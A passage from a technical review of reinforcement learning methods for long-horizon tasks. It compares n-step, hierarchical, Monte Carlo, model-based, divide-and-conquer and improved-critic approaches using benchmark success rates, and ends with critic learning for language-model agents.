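| IQL | 3 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| SAC+BC | 5 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| CRL | 62 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| n-step TD | 78 | 92 | 53 | 0 |
| SHARSA | 42 | 90 | 55 | 15 |

The zeros for eight cubes point to another difficulty. Even with perfect values, a policy still has to work out the next motor command for a distant goal, and in a maze the right command depends on the whole layout. Park and colleagues found that splitting the policy into two levels helped even when both levels only imitated the data, but it helped on different tasks than n-step returns did.

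Their method SHARSA shortens both the chain of backups and the policy's task:

1. A high-level flow policy, cloned from the data, proposes several subgoals. Each is a state that the agent might reach $n$ steps later.
2. A high-level Q-function scores the subgoals, and the agent takes the best. This function learns with SARSA in jumps of $n$ steps, so it doesn't need a maximum over actions.
3. A low-level policy, also cloned from the data, chooses the actions that lead to the subgoal.

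A variant called double SHARSA also uses a learned value function to choose among low-level actions. In Park and colleagues' experiments, only SHARSA and double SHARSA made real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them. More data sometimes lowered the scores.

SHARSA and n-step returns assume that the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches, because they treat the recorded $n$ steps as the way to get from a state to the one $n$ steps later. Double SHARSA relaxes this assumption to some extent. The OGBench scripts meet it, since the choice of button is random but each movement towards a button is purposeful. Data from clumsy operators may not meet it.

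Using $n$-step backups also reduces the number of backups only by a constant factor. If each 25-step backup has the same bias $\varepsilon$ as a one-step backup, the total error for the 1,000-step robot falls from $632\varepsilon$ to about $26\varepsilon$. Without discounting, a task ten times as long would still accumulate ten times the error.

### Learning without long chains

Monte Carlo learning trains on complete observed returns, so it avoids the chain of backups. In the humanoid maze, a simple regression on the number of steps each recording took to reach a state succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 3% for one-step TD. But observed returns measure the recorded behaviour, so they undervalue states from which the recordings took a roundabout route. They are also noisy if the environment is random. On the two puzzles, Monte Carlo regression reached 47% and 37%, well below n-step TD.

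Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that Monte Carlo learning can stitch together parts of different recordings to some extent, because the network generalises between similar states. The usual objection to Monte Carlo learning is that it can't do this. TD methods stitched slightly better, but network size made a much bigger difference. Their tasks were fairly simple, though, and CRL's 1% on the 20-button puzzle suggests that generalisation isn't always enough.

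On-policy methods can use long returns without off-policy bias because the current policy chose every action in them, but these returns are noisier and the methods need fresh data. Park points out in his essay that AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero combined search with Monte Carlo learning on board games, rather than TD learning. He believes that current Q-learning doesn't scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. The results on the lock and the robots fit this view.

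A learned model of the environment, like DreamerV3's, could supply on-policy data as imagined episodes, without more real experience. Longer imagined episodes reduce the reliance on bootstrapping, but the model's errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one.

In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) reduce both problems with a model that takes a sequence of actions and predicts only the final state. With 10-action sequences, imagining 100 steps takes 10 predictions instead of 100. To keep the agent from exploiting the model's mistakes, they choose only among action sequences proposed by a policy cloned from the data. On datasets of up to 100 million transitions, their method, MAC, performed best among the model-based offline methods they compared, and it often beat methods without a model. Its model is deterministic,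 so an environment with substantial randomness would need a more flexible one.

### Divide and conquer

Divide-and-conquer methods still bootstrap, but they build the value of a long route from two shorter ones. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, use the fact that in a deterministic goal-reaching task the best value is $\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the shortest route. If an agent can get from $s$ to $w$ in 300 steps and from $w$ to $g$ in 200, the shortest route from $s$ to $g$ takes at most 500. In terms of values,

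$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g)$$

with equality when $w$ lies on a shortest route. The learner can therefore use the product on the right as a training target. Halving a route of 1,024 steps reduces it to single steps in 10 rounds, whereas one-step backups need about 1,000.

Earlier methods searched all states for the best $w$, so one state with an overestimated value could spoil the target. Most worked only on simple two-dimensional tasks. TRL, from *Transitive RL*, considers only states between $s$ and $g$ on the same recorded trajectory, and it replaces the maximum with an expectile, as IQL does. It picks $w$ at random from these states, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length on average but can be much larger in unlucky cases. TRL matched $n$-step TD with the best $n$ for each task, without needing to choose an $n$.

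Jeon and Lee's method, DCRL, always divides a recorded segment in the middle and trains on the shortest pieces first. Since it doesn't choose among dividing points, it can't favour an overrated one. This gives the value of the recorded route, which may not be the shortest, so a second loss combines routes from different recordings with n-step targets. The success rates below are for the same tasks as before:

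| Method | Humanoid maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Eight cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo regression | 79 | 47 | 37 | 0 |
| TRL | 79 | 97 | 51 | 0 |
| DCRL | 93 | 100 | 87 | 5 |

When a fifth task with four cubes is included, DCRL's average is 64% and SHARSA's is 55%. SHARSA still did better on the cube tasks, scoring 74% to DCRL's 37% with four cubes and 15% to DCRL's 5% with eight. The cube tasks are shorter than the humanoid maze, so Jeon and Lee conclude that length isn't the only source of difficulty.

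Using fewer rounds doesn't necessarily reduce the total error. Suppose a route has 64 pieces that the learner knows exactly, and each combination adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Joining the pieces one after another takes 63 combinations, and so does joining them in pairs, then in fours, and so on. Jeon and Lee derive the same worst-case bound for both methods, and attribute DCRL's advantage to the order in which it learns and the absence of a maximum.

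The ablations support this. When training started with the longest segments, the success rate in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. On a version of the combination lock with 2,048 states, the average error over long distances was 9.1 steps both for n-step TD and for DCRL without its ordering. With the ordering, DCRL's error stayed close to the 1.8 steps measured at 1,024 states.

The product rule in TRL and DCRL applies only to tasks where the agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible, and it relies on a deterministic environment. Nobody has yet shown that it works at the same scale for tasks with general rewards.

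### Better losses and larger critics

Other researchers expect one-step learning to scale with a better loss. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, keep the one-step target and add penalties for estimates that contradict each other across a recorded trajectory. Suppose each step costs 1, there is no discounting, and the estimate for a state is −50. A state ten steps earlier on the recording must then be worth at least −60, since the agent could repeat the recorded actions:

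- If its estimate is −70, the loss pushes it up.
- If its estimate is −55, the loss leaves it alone, because a better route may exist. A ten-step target would pull it down to −60.
- If the best action there has an estimate of −65, the later estimate of −50 looks too high, and the loss pushes it down.

In the same humanoid maze, but with agents that trained offline and then online, one-step TD never succeeded. The best n-step target reached 38% with $n = 4$ and fell to 6% with $n = 64$. The new method, LQL, reached 76% using trajectories of 64 steps. Across the wider set of tasks, it added about 5% to the computing time. No reward was positive, so true Q-values could not exceed zero, but the average Q-value rose above zero in 14 of the 15 one-step runs. LQL's values stayed in the possible range. The low scores for long n-step returns contrast with the 78% in Jeon and Lee's comparison. The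 experiments used different data and training procedures, so an $n$ that works well in one setting may work poorly in another.

LQL's penalties treat one recorded outcome as if it were the average, so a lucky trajectory can push an estimate too high. When Abraham and colleagues added noise to the actions in several tasks, LQL still matched or beat one-step TD. Its scores also rose as the trajectories got longer. This result supports using a better loss, but also Park's view that distant states need a more direct connection than a chain of one-step backups.

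The other reply is that critics have been too small or badly designed. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) found in *TQL* that large transformer critics fail because their attention collapses, so that the network bases its output on only a few of its inputs. On one group of tasks, enlarging an ordinary transformer critic cut the success rate from 46% to 6%. The method adds a loss that keeps the attention spread out. TQL's performance improved by 43% as the critic grew from 0.4 to 26 million parameters, while earlier methods got 10.6% worse on average.

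Park and colleagues' unsuccessful tests with transformers therefore don't rule out that a better-designed large critic could work. But TQL's own tests didn't include the four long tasks, and it succeeded only 7% of the time on tasks with three cubes.

A critic can also compute each value in several small steps, as a flow policy does with actions. *floq* (2025) took this approach and reported that adding steps was a better way to increase a critic's capacity than enlarging a standard network. Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, argue that later steps can correct errors in earlier ones, and that the network can follow changing targets without rewriting its features. With many updates per environment step and some offline data, these critics performed about twice as well as standard ones and needed about a fifth of the data. They fit noisy,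 moving targets better, but the targets still contain the bias from the next state's estimate.

### Value learning for language-model agents

Language-model agents that browse, shop or write code also face long tasks with a single reward at the end. They usually learn on-policy, but that doesn't guarantee good value estimates. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested the critic of a standard PPO agent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). It estimated the true value of intermediate states by running the agent many times from each one, then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions correctly. The critic's accuracy fell with distance from the end and was close to chance in the most distant third. Its loss fell at first, then rose and fluctuated. Bootstrapping may not be the main cause, since the reward at the end also gives little information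 about any single early action.

Sampling many continuations from every intermediate state would give better value estimates, but it takes a lot of compute. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a method that samples them only where they should most reduce the critic's error. The method assigns credit to whole segments of a task instead of single steps, which shortens the chain of backups much as n-step returns do. With the same amount of generated text, it beat GRPO, a common on-policy method without a critic, and VinePPO, which relies on sampled continuations. On a web-research benchmark, it reached 55.4% with a 9-billion-parameter model, 7.2 points above the strongest alternative.

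Off-policy learning would let these agents reuse old attempts. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and Ling (2025) train a language model as a critic that expresses values in words instead of numbers. They argue that this needs fewer samples than policy-gradient methods, because the agent can learn from old data and from more detailed feedback. The agent's progress still depends on the critic's accuracy, and the PPO critics were least accurate in the early decisions of long tasks.
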